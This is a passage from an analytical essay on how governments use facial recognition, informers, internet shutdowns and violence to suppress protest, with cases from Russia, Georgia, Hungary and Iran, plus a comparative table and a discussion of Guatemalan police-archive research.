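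His prediction came within days, however, and the protests had other reasons to fade. The government soon granted their main demand, and the wave of infections must have kept many people at home. Workers who had lost income and students who wanted free speech also had less in common once the lockdowns ended. The arrests probably mattered most for the small minority who wanted political change, since ending zero-Covid did not satisfy them. The authorities evidently still worried about this group a year later, when Human Rights Watch called on them to release detained protesters and stop censoring posts about the anniversary.

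## Facial recognition in Russia, Georgia, Serbia, Turkey and Hungary

Chinese police traced the White Paper protesters after they had gone home. Moscow's police also trace protesters afterward, and they use cameras in the metro to stop people on their way to a protest. Russia's elections no longer threaten its government, but the opposition has had more freedom in the other four countries, and in Hungary it won the election of April 2026. A government that can lose an election has an extra reason to be careful about whom it punishes, since the people it fines can vote.

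### How the Moscow metro recognizes a passenger

When Moscow announced its facial recognition network in 2017, it had connected about 3,000 of the city's 160,000 cameras. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had the technology by September 2020. *Surveillance of the population*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), gives a later but lower figure of roughly 77,000, one third of about 230,000 cameras. The network includes the metro, where a camera photographs passengers as they walk through the gates.

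*How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, explains how police match faces. Developers train the software on a large collection of photographs to estimate how similar two faces are, from 0% to 100%. To identify someone in a video, police compare the person's face with photographs from current and expired passports, social security cards and social media. Case files show matches at about 78%, including one of Dmitry Ivanov, an activist who was wearing a medical mask. Nobody has published the score at which police may act.

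A facial recognition search produces fewer false matches when it covers fewer people. Suppose the software wrongly matches a face with one stranger in 100,000. Searching the photographs of 12 million residents would produce about 120 false matches, while searching those of 30,000 people whose phones were near a protest would usually produce none. Developers told OVD-Info that police could use phone records to narrow a search this way.

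To find someone they have already identified, police add that person to a watchlist, and software checks passengers at the metro gates against it. According to court papers quoted in OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023), an operator of the metro's system, Sfera, texted officers on 22 August 2022 that a woman listed for taking part in a rally had entered Novoperedelkino station. They took her off the train. In another case, the operator reported a man at 19:44, and officers caught him on the platform at 19:46. Surveillance of him had begun on 21 September 2022, the day the government announced a mass draft for the war in Ukraine.

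False matches do less harm here than they did in Xinjiang, because an officer can check a passenger's documents and release anyone who was wrongly matched. That should keep the risk to uninvolved people (q0) low, although nobody has published the number of mistaken stops.

### The Glukhin case

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Russian law lets people demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". Police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. These did not give his name, but police identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the metro a week after his journey. A court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object and fined him 20,000 roubles, about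 283 euros.

Russian police don't have to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin could not prove that they had used it on him. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that they had, because they identified him so quickly and the government offered no other explanation. The government had also cited a decree requiring metro cameras that could detect wanted people, and the judges took this as an implicit admission.

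On 4 July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros in damages and 6,400 euros in costs. It said that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting, but it had no measurement of this effect. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the judges did not forbid the technology and left room for governments that adopt detailed rules and adequate safeguards.

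The ruling has had little effect in Russia, which left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and refuses to carry out the court's decisions, even on events before that date. As of August 2023, Russian courts had rejected every challenge to these detentions that OVD-Info knew of.

### Detentions after and before protests

At first, Russian police used facial recognition against protesters mainly after protests had ended. On 21 April 2021, people in Moscow rallied for the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the police used no violence and made few arrests. Four days later, officers woke a student, Artem Pugachev, in his dormitory. In court he watched footage from an ordinary street camera, which was frozen at the moment he turned his face towards the camera. The court sentenced him to ten days in jail. The authorities may favour this approach partly because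 it produces no pictures of officers beating a crowd.

OVD-Info linked 363 later detentions to that day's protests. By official figures, which often undercount crowds, about 6,000 people attended in Moscow. Even if all 363 had been there, only about 6% of the crowd would have been detained later. Regular protesters face a more serious risk. Someone who faced a 6% risk at each of five rallies would have about a 27% chance of at least one detention (1 − 0.94⁵), and repeat offences carry heavier penalties. The authorities can also bring a case up to a year later, so people who attended a single rally may worry about it for months.

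Police were already stopping some people before they reached protests. Reuters' *'Face control'* (2021) reports that police detained Georgy Malets, a photo blogger, in the metro before he could reach a rally in January 2021, and told him that a camera system had identified him. Such detentions became much more common after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions that year. According to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*, 37 of them took place on Victory Day, 9 May, and 43 on Russia's national day, 12 June.

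Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* draws on a review of more than 2,000 court cases and interviews with 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. All but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Police held them for ten minutes to 18 hours and charged none of them. At least 12 signed a document either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. Some had been nowhere near a protest, including a man going to the theatre with his wife and children and a woman taking her mother to the doctor.

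All 29 were critics of the government, and most had protested before, which suggests the targeting was fairly accurate. But people stopped by mistake are less likely to talk to a journalist, so the interviews can't show how often such mistakes happened.

It is harder to tell whether the detentions reduced protest. Removing 37 people barely changes the size of a crowd in a city as large as Moscow. It could still matter a great deal in the threshold model, because people who have protested before probably join early and encourage others. Detention didn't always change people's minds. Police detained Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, while he was on his way to an anti-war protest in May 2022, and again that evening. In June he handed out badges reading "No to War". Police detained him again in June, August and September.

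Others changed how they travelled. The Star's *The cyber gulag* (2023) describes an activist whom police had detained five times in a year because of the metro's cameras. She avoided the metro whenever she had to be on time. Some Russians have tried makeup designed to confuse the software, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

The authorities later found other uses for the system. *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports a rights group's account of a 19-year-old who was contesting his draft order in court. Police detained him in the metro and took him to a conscription centre, where about 20 other young men were reportedly being held in similar circumstances.

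### The Safe City study

Many Russian cities run their cameras under a federal programme called Safe City. Researchers can compare these cities because they installed cameras at different times and in different numbers. In *Safe City, Silent Opposition*, Martínez Pérez compares 180 cities from 2011 to 2021, using government contracts and documents.

According to the study, the effect of surveillance depends on how much of a city it covers. Partial coverage lets the police identify more of the people who attend rallies. Targeted repression should then rise, and opponents should replace mass rallies with spontaneous, disruptive acts (displacement). Once the system can follow everyone's movements, opposition of all kinds should decline, and repression should then fall too because hardly anyone would be left to punish.

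The conference abstract gives no results, so for now this is a hypothesis, and the study's dates may make it hard to test. Most regions began introducing Safe City in 2015 or 2016, but facial recognition came later. The investigative news site VSquare reports that NtechLab, one of Moscow's suppliers, had its system in only five regions in 2021 and in 60 by October 2023. Many of the 180 cities probably had only ordinary cameras for most of the study period, and in China those only seemed to push protests a few hundred metres away. A weak effect before 2021 would therefore be poor evidence about Russian cities now. However, ending the study in 2021 avoids the wartime laws that make later years hard to interpret.

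Solo protests like Glukhin's also have a simpler explanation than displacement by cameras, since the law already gave people a reason to demonstrate alone.

### Prison, exile and local protest

Recent Russian figures are roughly what one would expect if dense surveillance suppresses both protest and arrests. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) contains the latest of the counts below. The counts measure different things and include only the cases OVD-Info knows about.

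| Period | Kind of detention | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | After a protest | 219 |
| 2021 | After a protest | 454 |
| 2022 | Preventive, using facial recognition | 141 |
| 2023 | At rallies | 953 |
| 2024 | At rallies | 1,244 |
| 2025, to 8 December | At rallies | 362 |

Only 38 of the detentions in 2025 were at anti-war rallies. But punishment had also become much harsher. Criticizing the army in public can now lead to prison, in some cases for up to 15 years. The average sentence in political cases rose from six years in 2021 to eight in 2025, and there were three times as many convictions in 2025 as before the war. *Political repression in Russia in 2025*, by the human rights group Memorial, reports that the group's list of recognized political prisoners grew from 803 to 1,265 that year, although 80% of the people added had been prosecuted before 2025.

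If cameras double the gap between q1 and q0 in the deterrence formula, and new laws make the punishment four times as severe, the deterrent becomes eight times as large, and there is no correct way to divide the increase between the cameras and the laws. But cameras seem to have played little part in many of the prison cases. OVD-Info recorded 264 new prosecutions for statements in 2025, and the vast majority concerned what people had written or said online. The police could find those people without facial recognition.

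Emigration also removed many of the people who might have organized protests, as it had in East Germany before the Wall. Hundreds of thousands of Russians left after the invasion. Of the 37 people charged in 2025 with evading the duties of a "foreign agent", a label the state gives to its critics, only two were still in Russia. That share overstates how many critics have left, because those abroad can speak freely and so are more likely to be charged. But a movement whose best-known figures live in Berlin or Vilnius would struggle to organize a march in Moscow even if the city had no cameras.

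In 2025 Russians still took to the streets somewhere in the country at least twice a month over construction projects, hot water or local government reform, and the police mostly left them alone. *Still holding on amidst growing digital repression?*, from the Stockholm research centre SCEEUS, describes activists moving to local and less sensitive issues for fear of repression. The pattern resembles that in China, where wage and housing protests continue under heavy surveillance.

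The Russian authorities' tolerance of protest has limits. In the Altai Republic in Siberia, several thousand people demanded the governor's resignation in June 2025 over a law abolishing village councils. The authorities allowed the rally and passed the law three days later. Over the following months they fined and jailed participants and charged one of the leaders, Aruna Arna, with inciting terrorism. They searched her home on the day she was due to fly to Moscow with thousands of signatures against the governor. In 2025 courts also sentenced 53 people over a single January 2024 gathering in Bashkortostan in support of a local activist. The authorities had moved 76 defendants in the case to other regions for trial, which made it harder for relatives and lawyers to reach them. Police have little need for facial recognition to find the leaders of a protest in a small community.

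### Masks and smaller groups in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia

Protest has been larger and more persistent in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia than in Russia. Their governments have also expanded surveillance but punish protesters less severely. In *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, Çetinkaya and Lubrani (2026) describe how protesters in the three countries adapted by covering their faces, avoiding recognizable symbols, taking turns as organizers and splitting into smaller actions at different times and places. Protesters also coordinated through encrypted messages and temporary accounts.

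Some people stayed away instead. In Turkey, students and young activists remained visible in the protests that followed the imprisonment of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, while journalists, academics and public employees increasingly withdrew or censored themselves. Punishment there often comes long after a demonstration or an online post. Çetinkaya and Lubrani conclude that surveillance sorts people by their tolerance for risk. This fits the deterrence formula, because with the same chance of being identified, a teacher who could lose her job has more to lose than a student who doesn't have one yet.

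The evidence for this sorting is thin, because the study only briefly compares three cases and has no surveys or counts of who attended. Students were prominent in protests long before facial recognition, so a young crowd doesn't show that cameras kept older people at home. In Serbia, students led huge protests after a railway station canopy in Novi Sad collapsed in November 2024 and killed 16 people. Çetinkaya and Lubrani note that the Serbian authorities invested heavily in cameras and facial recognition but relied on control of the media, delay and selective pressure rather than mass arrests. The threat from the cameras may have been weak because few people saw it carried out.

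Smaller, anonymous groups also have drawbacks for the opposition. When a crowd hides its leaders, the state has more trouble removing them, but the crowd has nobody to negotiate for it. Scattered actions also don't show hesitant people how many others agree with them.

Georgia is the best test of camera-based penalties. Mass protests in 2023 made the government withdraw a bill on "foreign agents", but it passed a similar law the following year. In November 2024 it suspended talks on joining the European Union, and people began to gather every evening outside parliament in Tbilisi. The government raised the fine for blocking a road tenfold, to 5,000 lari (about 1,800 dollars), more than two months' average pay. Police used street cameras to identify people outside parliament, and many learned of their fines only later.

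The protests continued daily for more than a year, although the crowds shrank from tens of thousands to far fewer on a typical evening. Fines may have contributed to that decline, but so may exhaustion, winter weather and the lack of any concession. In October 2025 the government replaced the fines for blocking roads with up to 15 days in detention, or up to a year in prison for a repeat offence. It introduced the same penalties for wearing a mask at a protest. The government evidently thought that the fines had not deterred enough protesters, and that masks were making it harder for its cameras to identify them.

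### The ban on Budapest Pride

Hungary's government threatened to use facial recognition on a whole crowd but didn't follow through. In March 2025 parliament banned assemblies that violated a 2021 "child protection" law, which restricted minors' access to depictions of homosexuality. The new rules made attending a banned event a minor offence, punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about 500 euros), and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition.

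The police banned Budapest Pride, but the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event, and it went ahead on 28 June 2025. Turnout estimates range from about 100,000 to 200,000, several times that of any earlier Pride in the city. In July the police announced they would not fine participants. Prosecutors later charged the mayor over his role in organizing the march.

This looks like backlash in the strict sense, since many people came because of the ban, but facial recognition was only one of their objections. The march had also become a protest against Prime Minister Viktor Orbán less than a year before an election, and the mayor's support probably made it feel safer. People may have doubted that the police would send out 100,000 fines. Each additional marcher made mass fines less likely, and fining so many voters before an election would have been a considerable political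 risk. The Russian police could detain a small part of a crowd to deter the rest, but the Hungarian police did not make an example of even a few marchers.

Orbán lost the election in April 2026, and Péter Magyar's government took office in May. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that police had accepted the next Pride march, planned for 27 June, but that rules that could justify action against the marchers were still in force; the march took place.

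On 13 October parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law, as Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) reports. Those provisions were the grounds for banning Pride. Human rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw serious gaps, according to Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026). One gap may be police use of facial recognition, which the 2025 changes extended to minor offences in general. Making Pride legal again does not by itself remove that power.

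## Surveillance and the uprisings in Iran

NtechLab, one of the companies behind Moscow's facial recognition, also sold its software to Iran. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) traced the sale through leaked contracts, the earliest from August 2019. But the best-documented use of surveillance in Iran is against women who go out without a headscarf.

### Enforcing the dress code

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her for allegedly breaking this rule. The protests that followed, known as "Woman, Life, Freedom", lasted for months. *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on the country, reports that security forces used assault rifles and shotguns against protesters and that at least 551 people died.

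The UN's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes Nazer, a phone app that Iranian police and vetted members of the public now use to enforce hijab rules. The mission obtained a copy of the app. A user who sees an uncovered woman in a car enters the place, date, time and licence plate. The system flags the car for the police and immediately texts its registered owner a warning that police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. An update in September 2024 extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

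A licence plate identifies a car's owner rather than the woman sitting in it. This may suit the government, because it gives husbands, fathers and taxi drivers a reason to make women cover up. The authorities put similar pressure on businesses. Between June and October 2025 they closed at least 50, including cafés and restaurants, for serving uncovered women, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026).

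In April 2024 the police began the Noor plan, a nationwide campaign to enforce the compulsory hijab. That month the state flew drones over Tehran and the south to look for uncovered women, and a Tehran university reportedly installed facial recognition at its gate. A human rights group counted at least 618 arrests under the plan that year. Parliament had passed a hijab law with prison terms of up to ten years, but the Supreme National Security Council suspended it in December 2024, a day after it was due to take effect. As of March 2026 the president had still not signed the law.

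Many women kept defying the rule. A March 2025 Associated Press report, carried in National Herald's *Iran using surveillance to target women violating headscarf law*, described continuing public disobedience. Officials reported more than 97,500 warnings during the New Year holiday that spring, and in October a Tehran official announced that 80,000 trained volunteers would monitor women's dress. Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026) describes many uncovered women in streets, universities and cafés and on public transport. Iran International is an opposition broadcaster, but the government's own figures also point to widespread defiance.

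These figures don't include a compliance rate, so the number of women who cover their hair only because of the cameras can't be estimated from them. They do suggest that identifying women was not the main obstacle to enforcement. The state could find women easily enough, but most of them received a warning, and there were only 618 arrests in a country with tens of millions of women. In the deterrence formula, technology raised the chance of some punishment (q1), while the usual punishment (C) stayed small. The suspended law would have increased the punishment, but the government apparently thought this too risky.

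### Arrests before the uprising

By late 2025 the authorities were also using preventive repression extensively. Israel bombed Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and some in Israel and the exiled opposition hoped the attack would set off an uprising. Ynet's *Troops in streets and executions* reports that security forces began widespread arrests and set up checkpoints within days of the first strikes. In August the police announced that they had arrested 21,000 "suspects".

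The authorities also cut off the SIM cards of journalists and human rights defenders, which could lock them out of their bank accounts as well as their phones. To get service back, some had to delete posts or publish praise of the government. Sato cites reports that intelligence agencies collected social media follower lists and account activity in bulk.

On 12 December agents arrested the Nobel Peace Prize winner Narges Mohammadi and other women activists at a memorial ceremony in Mashhad. Sixteen days later, protests over the cost of living broke out at Tehran's Grand Bazaar. They spread to all 31 provinces, and protesters soon also demanded a change of national leadership.

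No public document shows what Iranian intelligence expected that month. The government's first moves look improvised, which suggests it had not foreseen the scale of the protests. On 29 December, President Masoud Pezeshkian urged officials to listen to the protesters. Two days later the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, appointed a new deputy commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers directly to him.

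Better surveillance might not have helped the government much. Anyone could see that the economy was collapsing, just as the Stasi could see why East Germans were leaving. A list of known dissidents would have missed many of the participants. In January and February, Sato heard from many people with no history of activism, and describes the protesters as a cross-section of Iranian society. Lists of who followed critical accounts might have identified some of them, but following such an account is a very weak sign that someone is about to march.

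### The shutdown and the killings

Security forces killed at least 28 protesters and bystanders between 31 December and 3 January, and the protests kept growing. On 3 January Khamenei said rioters should "be put in their place". On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines across the country, and the killing escalated sharply soon afterwards. On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to end the protests "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran and nearby cities saw them fire rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds.

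Estimates of the number of dead differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Deaths | Who gives the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,117 | Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, a state body | All deaths, including security forces and 690 people it called "rioters" |
| Over 7,000 | HRANA, an Iranian human rights group | Up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 members of the security forces, among others |
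| Over 30,000 | Abdelilah and Métézeau, citing unnamed early estimates | 8 and 9 January |
| Over 36,500 | Iran International, citing classified documents, field reports and witnesses | 8 and 9 January |

The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran uses HRANA's figure but says it could not reach a precise estimate of its own. HRANA probably missed many deaths, because the shutdown blocked reports and officials pressed families to stay silent or to say terrorists had killed their relatives. The two highest figures may be right, but there is much less public evidence for them. Even the government's total is nearly six times the 551 deaths of 2022.

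The size of the crowds is also uncertain. The UN mission refers to millions of people on the streets, while Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) mentions tens of thousands. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with an estimate, also cited by the mission, of more than 50,000 arrests. Crowd size greatly affects any estimate of the danger each protester faced. Assuming 6,500 protesters died, the risk of death was about one in 300 if two million people protested, but about one in eight if 50,000 did.

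In Iran, soldiers fired mainly at people who had come out to protest, whereas the bombing of Vietnamese villages could kill people whatever they did. Staying indoors in Iran was much safer, although bystanders died too. Patrols with machine guns later drove through residential streets ordering people to go inside. The gap between q1 and q0 in the deterrence formula was therefore large, even though the soldiers didn't know who they were shooting. A government willing to shoot at a protest can punish protesters selectively without identifying anyone.

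### What the government could see without the internet

Gohdes's work on Syria suggests that a government that shuts down the internet also loses information about its opponents. Iran's National Information Network can reduce this loss by keeping domestic websites and approved apps running, so the state can still monitor them, while the country is cut off from the global internet. But on 8 January the authorities disrupted much of the domestic network too, presumably because they cared more about stopping protesters from coordinating, and about hiding the killings, than about reading messages.

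In October 2026 two defectors from the security forces told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle about other ways the authorities watched the streets. El Dostor's *مراكز قيادة سرية ومراقبة شديدة للمحتجين.. كيف تعاملت إيران مع الاحتجاجات؟* (2026) summarizes their account. The defectors said that senior officers from different agencies sat together in secret control rooms and watched live pictures from cameras around Tehran on large screens. The officers also received reports from forces on the ground, posts from X and Telegram, and intercepted communications. Drones followed the marches, and plainclothes agents joined them. Some agents steered the crowds towards places where security forces were waiting.

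The shutdown would have cut these rooms off from most of the posts and many of the intercepts, but not from the cameras, drones or agents. Those were probably the more useful sources for breaking up a march, because a commander needs to know where the crowd is heading but doesn't need the names of the people in it.

The defectors' account is plausible but hard to check. Deutsche Welle spent months making sure the men were not working for the Iranian government, according to Gooya News' *مأموران جداشده از جمهوری اسلامی در مستندی رازهای پنهان سرکوب معترضان* (2026). The broadcaster could not confirm one officer's statement that he had never fired on protesters or ordered anyone else to. Both men also have reasons to play down their part. T13's *La "máquina de matar" secreta del régimen de Irán* (2026) reports that Iran's embassy in Berlin "categorically" rejected the allegations.

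The near-total shutdown lasted about three weeks. Small and medium-sized businesses that depended on online sales reported losing as much as 80% to 90% of their revenue. The government lost less information than the length of the shutdown suggests, because people still had videos and messages on their phones. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that armed agents at checkpoints routinely stopped cars and searched passengers' phones.

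### The search for participants

According to Human Rights Watch, witness statements and state media reports indicate that security forces used footage from street cameras and drones to identify protesters. Police arrested many people at home, days after they had protested.

The leaked contracts show how software could have helped the state identify protesters. In November 2020, a company that buys equipment for the state paid about 80,000 euros for a licence to search recorded video and photographs. The software could supposedly compare a face with 100 million others, enough to cover everyone in Iran, in under three seconds. Officers could use it to trace protesters after they had gone home, as Russian police do. It can also list the people who regularly appear near a target. A second contract, from 2021, covered live recognition on only 200 cameras, far fewer than Moscow has.

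Police may have used it on the January footage. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher who examined the documents for Abdelilah and Métézeau, said he assumed the system was running at the time, but nobody has been able to confirm this inside Iran. Officers can also trace people from ordinary footage. During the 2022 protests, a bank's camera filmed a man handing out leaflets. Security forces used the recording to find his family and went to his 13-year-old daughter's school to arrest her. She was badly injured as they pursued her.

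Fear of identification kept some of the wounded away from hospitals. *Supreme Leader's Deadly Order* (McClure, 2026) reports that emergency staff in one town described young people who avoided treatment because they thought registering as trauma patients would lead to their arrest. They had reason to worry, since security officers had raided a hospital in Ilam on 4 January and beaten injured protesters there. Milad Ebrahimi, a protester in the Kurdish town of Kamyaran, stayed away from hospital with a gunshot wound, but the Revolutionary Guards arrested him at home on 1 February.

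By 26 January the authorities had summoned at least 11,000 people. By 17 February prosecutors had received 10,538 cases and issued 8,843 indictments. These numbers are weak evidence of how accurately the police identified people, because many cases rested on confessions, and a government that can force confessions has less need for reliable camera matches. Human Rights Watch reviewed 139 confessions that state media had broadcast. One prisoner said that interrogators wrote the confessions and gave electric shocks to people who refused to sign.

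The government also used informers. One defector said that plainclothes agents dye their hair in unusual colours, hold parties and spend months getting to know protesters. In September 2026 the government asked its supporters to report dissidents abroad through an online portal or a messaging app, according to The National's *Iran begins new push to 'identify and punish traitors' living abroad* (2026).

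Reuters interviewed more than 75 human rights experts, lawyers and other Iranians and concluded that Iran was seeing its fiercest repression in decades. Iranian investigators first jailed Pouriya, a 21-year-old engineering student, for filming protests in his home town, then accused him in March of helping to kill a local official. Zahra, a student in Istanbul, received panicked calls from her family because intelligence officers had threatened to arrest her mother over Zahra's Instagram posts. The officers did not need AI to find a public Instagram account, and because Zahra was abroad, they could punish her only through a relative.

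### War, executions and strikes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei that day. President Donald Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. Some people danced in the streets at the news of Khamenei's death. On 1 March the Revolutionary Guards texted Iranians that they would treat any action that disrupted security as cooperation with the enemy. Internet traffic fell to about 1% of normal. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader, and the government survived months of attacks.

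The war gave the authorities another reason to arrest people and allowed them to use harsher laws. Under a 2025 law, unauthorized marches in wartime were already punishable by five to ten years in prison. Amnesty International reported more than 6,000 arbitrary arrests after the war began. By 8 October, the authorities had executed at least 34 people over the January protests, according to an Iran Human Rights count reported in International Business Times' *Iran Has Executed Dozens Of January Protesters* (2026). By comparison, they had executed 12 men over the 2022 protests, across more than three years.

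Many Iranians told Reuters that people who wanted to protest were too frightened to do so. That is probably true, but it doesn't show what frightened them. They had seen mass killings and then executions on television, and for months they had to worry about air strikes. RFE/RL's *'Afraid To Talk'* reports that officials warned people not to talk to US-funded Persian-language media. The most frightened people may therefore be missing from these interviews.

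Opposition continued in other forms. On 16 September 2026, the fourth anniversary of Amini's death, shopkeepers closed their shops in at least eight towns and cities in western Iran, according to videos and messages sent to Iran International. Before the closures, security forces had arrested at least 20 young people in one of the towns, a rights monitor reported. Troops patrolled the markets, and a second group said the troops pressed shopkeepers to reopen.

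This looks like displacement. A strike gives soldiers no crowd to shoot at, but a closed shop is easier to trace to its owner than a face in a crowd, so surveillance alone would make striking the more dangerous choice. If the shopkeepers chose to strike to avoid being shot, they were responding to the killings more than to the cameras. Shop strikes may also suit these towns, and a one-day closure is a much smaller challenge than the January protests.

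### Did violence or technology save the government?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the government survived through extreme violence rather than technological control. The order of events supports their argument. Over eleven days, the protests spread to every province even though the authorities had cameras, drones, infiltrators and phone monitoring. The large protests ended only after security forces began killing far more people.

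The shutdown began the same evening, however. It is also a technology of control, though it does not depend on AI. Sato found that it significantly disrupted coordination among protesters. Because the two measures started within hours of each other, their timing can't show how much each contributed. The shutdown may even have made the violence less effective in some places by keeping news of the killings from people it would have frightened.

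Both measures depended on men who obeyed orders. Local leaders in Leipzig held back in 1989, but Iranian commanders gave the order and enough of their forces carried it out. Surveillance inside those forces may have helped keep them obedient, since the defectors said the state closely monitored its intelligence agents' private lives, even their choice of spouse. Neither Anastasopoulos and Lian nor the UN investigators show how much this mattered.

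Their argument is therefore convincing about January, at least for facial recognition and prediction. It is less certain for the months since. They accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of people the state already suspects, and matching faces from a filmed march with identity photographs is a similar task. If such matches led to many of the later arrests, the technology may have helped prevent a second uprising even though it did not stop the first.

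Police records might show whether the first lead to each person arrested at home came from a camera, a phone, an informer or another prisoner's confession. This would help establish how much facial recognition contributed to these arrests. Researchers could also compare districts that had live facial recognition with similar districts that did not, to see whether protests in the districts with the technology grew more slowly before 8 January and whether fewer people came out again afterwards.

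To separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the shootings, researchers would need hourly records of protests in many towns. The whole country lost its connections on the same evening, but the UN mission had reports of killings between 8 and 10 January from only about nine provinces. If protests stopped just as quickly in towns where nobody was shot, the shutdown or the presence of troops probably caused much of the decline. A lack of reports doesn't prove that a town was spared, though, and the Iranian government has never let the mission into the country to check.

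## Why opposition fell in some cases and grew in others

Two cases suggest that better information is not enough to suppress opposition. Iran's government had cameras, drones and informers in January 2026, yet it still faced an uprising in every province. Russian gunners in Chechnya often did not know whom they were shelling, yet insurgent attacks fell in the villages they hit.

The table compares the main cases. Its last column describes what happened to opposition, which surveillance did not necessarily cause.

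| Case | What the state could see | Whom it punished | When it acted | Who enforced | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland to 1989 | Informers' reports | Mostly individuals | Before and after mobilization | Secret police | Less shirking; effect on strikes unclear |
| East Germany to 1989 | Files on critics, reports on grievances | Mostly individuals | Mostly before | Secret police, backed by Soviet troops until the late 1980s | Little for 36 years, then mass protest |
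| Bombing in South Vietnam | A computer grade for each hamlet | Whole hamlets | After | American and South Vietnamese forces | Grew |
| Shelling in Chechnya | Very little | Whole villages | After | Russian artillery | Fewer attacks for 90 days |
| Drones in Pakistan | Calls and movements | Individuals, plus civilians nearby | After | CIA | Fell locally, may have grown elsewhere |
| Gaza from 2023 | Reportedly a score for almost everyone | Suspected militants, plus many civilians nearby | After | Israeli army | Hamas replaced most of its losses, by American estimates |
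| Xinjiang from 2017 | Phones, travel, home life | Named people, often for their faith, age or family | Before | Police and over a million officials | Almost none visible |
| Other Chinese cities | Faces, phones, neighbours' complaints | Mostly listed individuals | Mostly before | Police and grid workers | Smaller surges where police had AI; local protest still common |
| White Paper protests, 2022 | Phones and faces | Participants and some passers-by | After | Police | Ended soon after the government gave way |
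| Moscow since 2021 | Faces in streets and the metro | Mostly known critics | Before and after | Police and courts | Few rallies |
| Georgia since 2024 | Faces outside parliament | Participants | After | Police, mainly through fines | Shrank but continued daily for over a year |
| Budapest Pride, 2025 | Faces, if police had chosen to look | No marchers | Ban beforehand | Nobody fined the marchers | Record turnout |
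| Iran, January 2026 | Cameras, drones, infiltrators | Anyone on the streets | Before, then during | Soldiers and Revolutionary Guards | Grew, then stopped after mass killings |

The table probably has too few cases of successful preventive repression, because when prevention works there is no uprising to write about. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) notes that most writing on human rights concerns mass killing and torture, which governments tend to use against activists who have already mobilized. It urges researchers of digital technology to study preventive repression more.

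### Information and selectivity

Governments that knew a lot about their opponents did not consistently contain opposition better than governments that knew little. The Stasi and Iranian intelligence both had extensive information on known critics, but many of the people who protested in East Germany and Iran had never been activists. Moscow's police have had more success with watchlists, perhaps because few new people have dared to join the critics the police already know.

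How selectively a state targets people explains more of the outcomes in the table. Bombing in Vietnam hit people regardless of what they had done, and the insurgency grew. Moscow's police mostly stop known critics, and rallies have become rare. Iranian soldiers fired mainly at people on the streets, and the large protests ended.

In Chechnya and Xinjiang, visible opposition fell even though the government punished people with little regard for what they had done. Kalyvas's exception for dictators with no armed rival could explain Xinjiang, where no organization could protect Uyghurs from the police. It could explain Chechnya only if the insurgents who lived in the villages were too weak to protect anybody.

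Gaza is hard to classify, because the army reportedly chose individual targets but accepted many deaths around them.

### Repression before and after people mobilize

The best test of timing comes from the archive of Guatemala's National Police. The officers who wrote the files did not expect outsiders to read them, and the archive was found by accident years later. *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* (Sullivan 2016) uses records from 1975 to 1985, during the country's civil war, to compare police action against organizing, such as secret meetings, training and fundraising, with action against open challenges, including marches, strikes and armed attacks. Dissent declined after the police repressed organizing and escalated after they repressed open challenges.

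The archive holds about 10 million documents, most of them about ordinary crime. A pilot study found that more than 95% of the politically relevant ones came from two offices. Sullivan's project then reviewed all 300,000-plus documents from those offices over eight months and sorted the events in them into nearly a hundred types.

Sullivan's instrumental variable for repression was the share of abuses in each municipality that human rights groups had documented over the previous six months. Guatemala's government depended on foreign aid and loans, and its officials watched these groups' reports. One former army officer told an interviewer that the authorities should pay squatters off rather than have them "cleansed", because of the international coverage.

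By this method, each act of repression against organizing prevented between 0.56 and 0.97 open challenges. In five versions of the analysis, each act of repression against an open challenge led to about four more open challenges. In the sixth, it led to 17 more.

I would not lean on those numbers, because the instrument behaves strangely.

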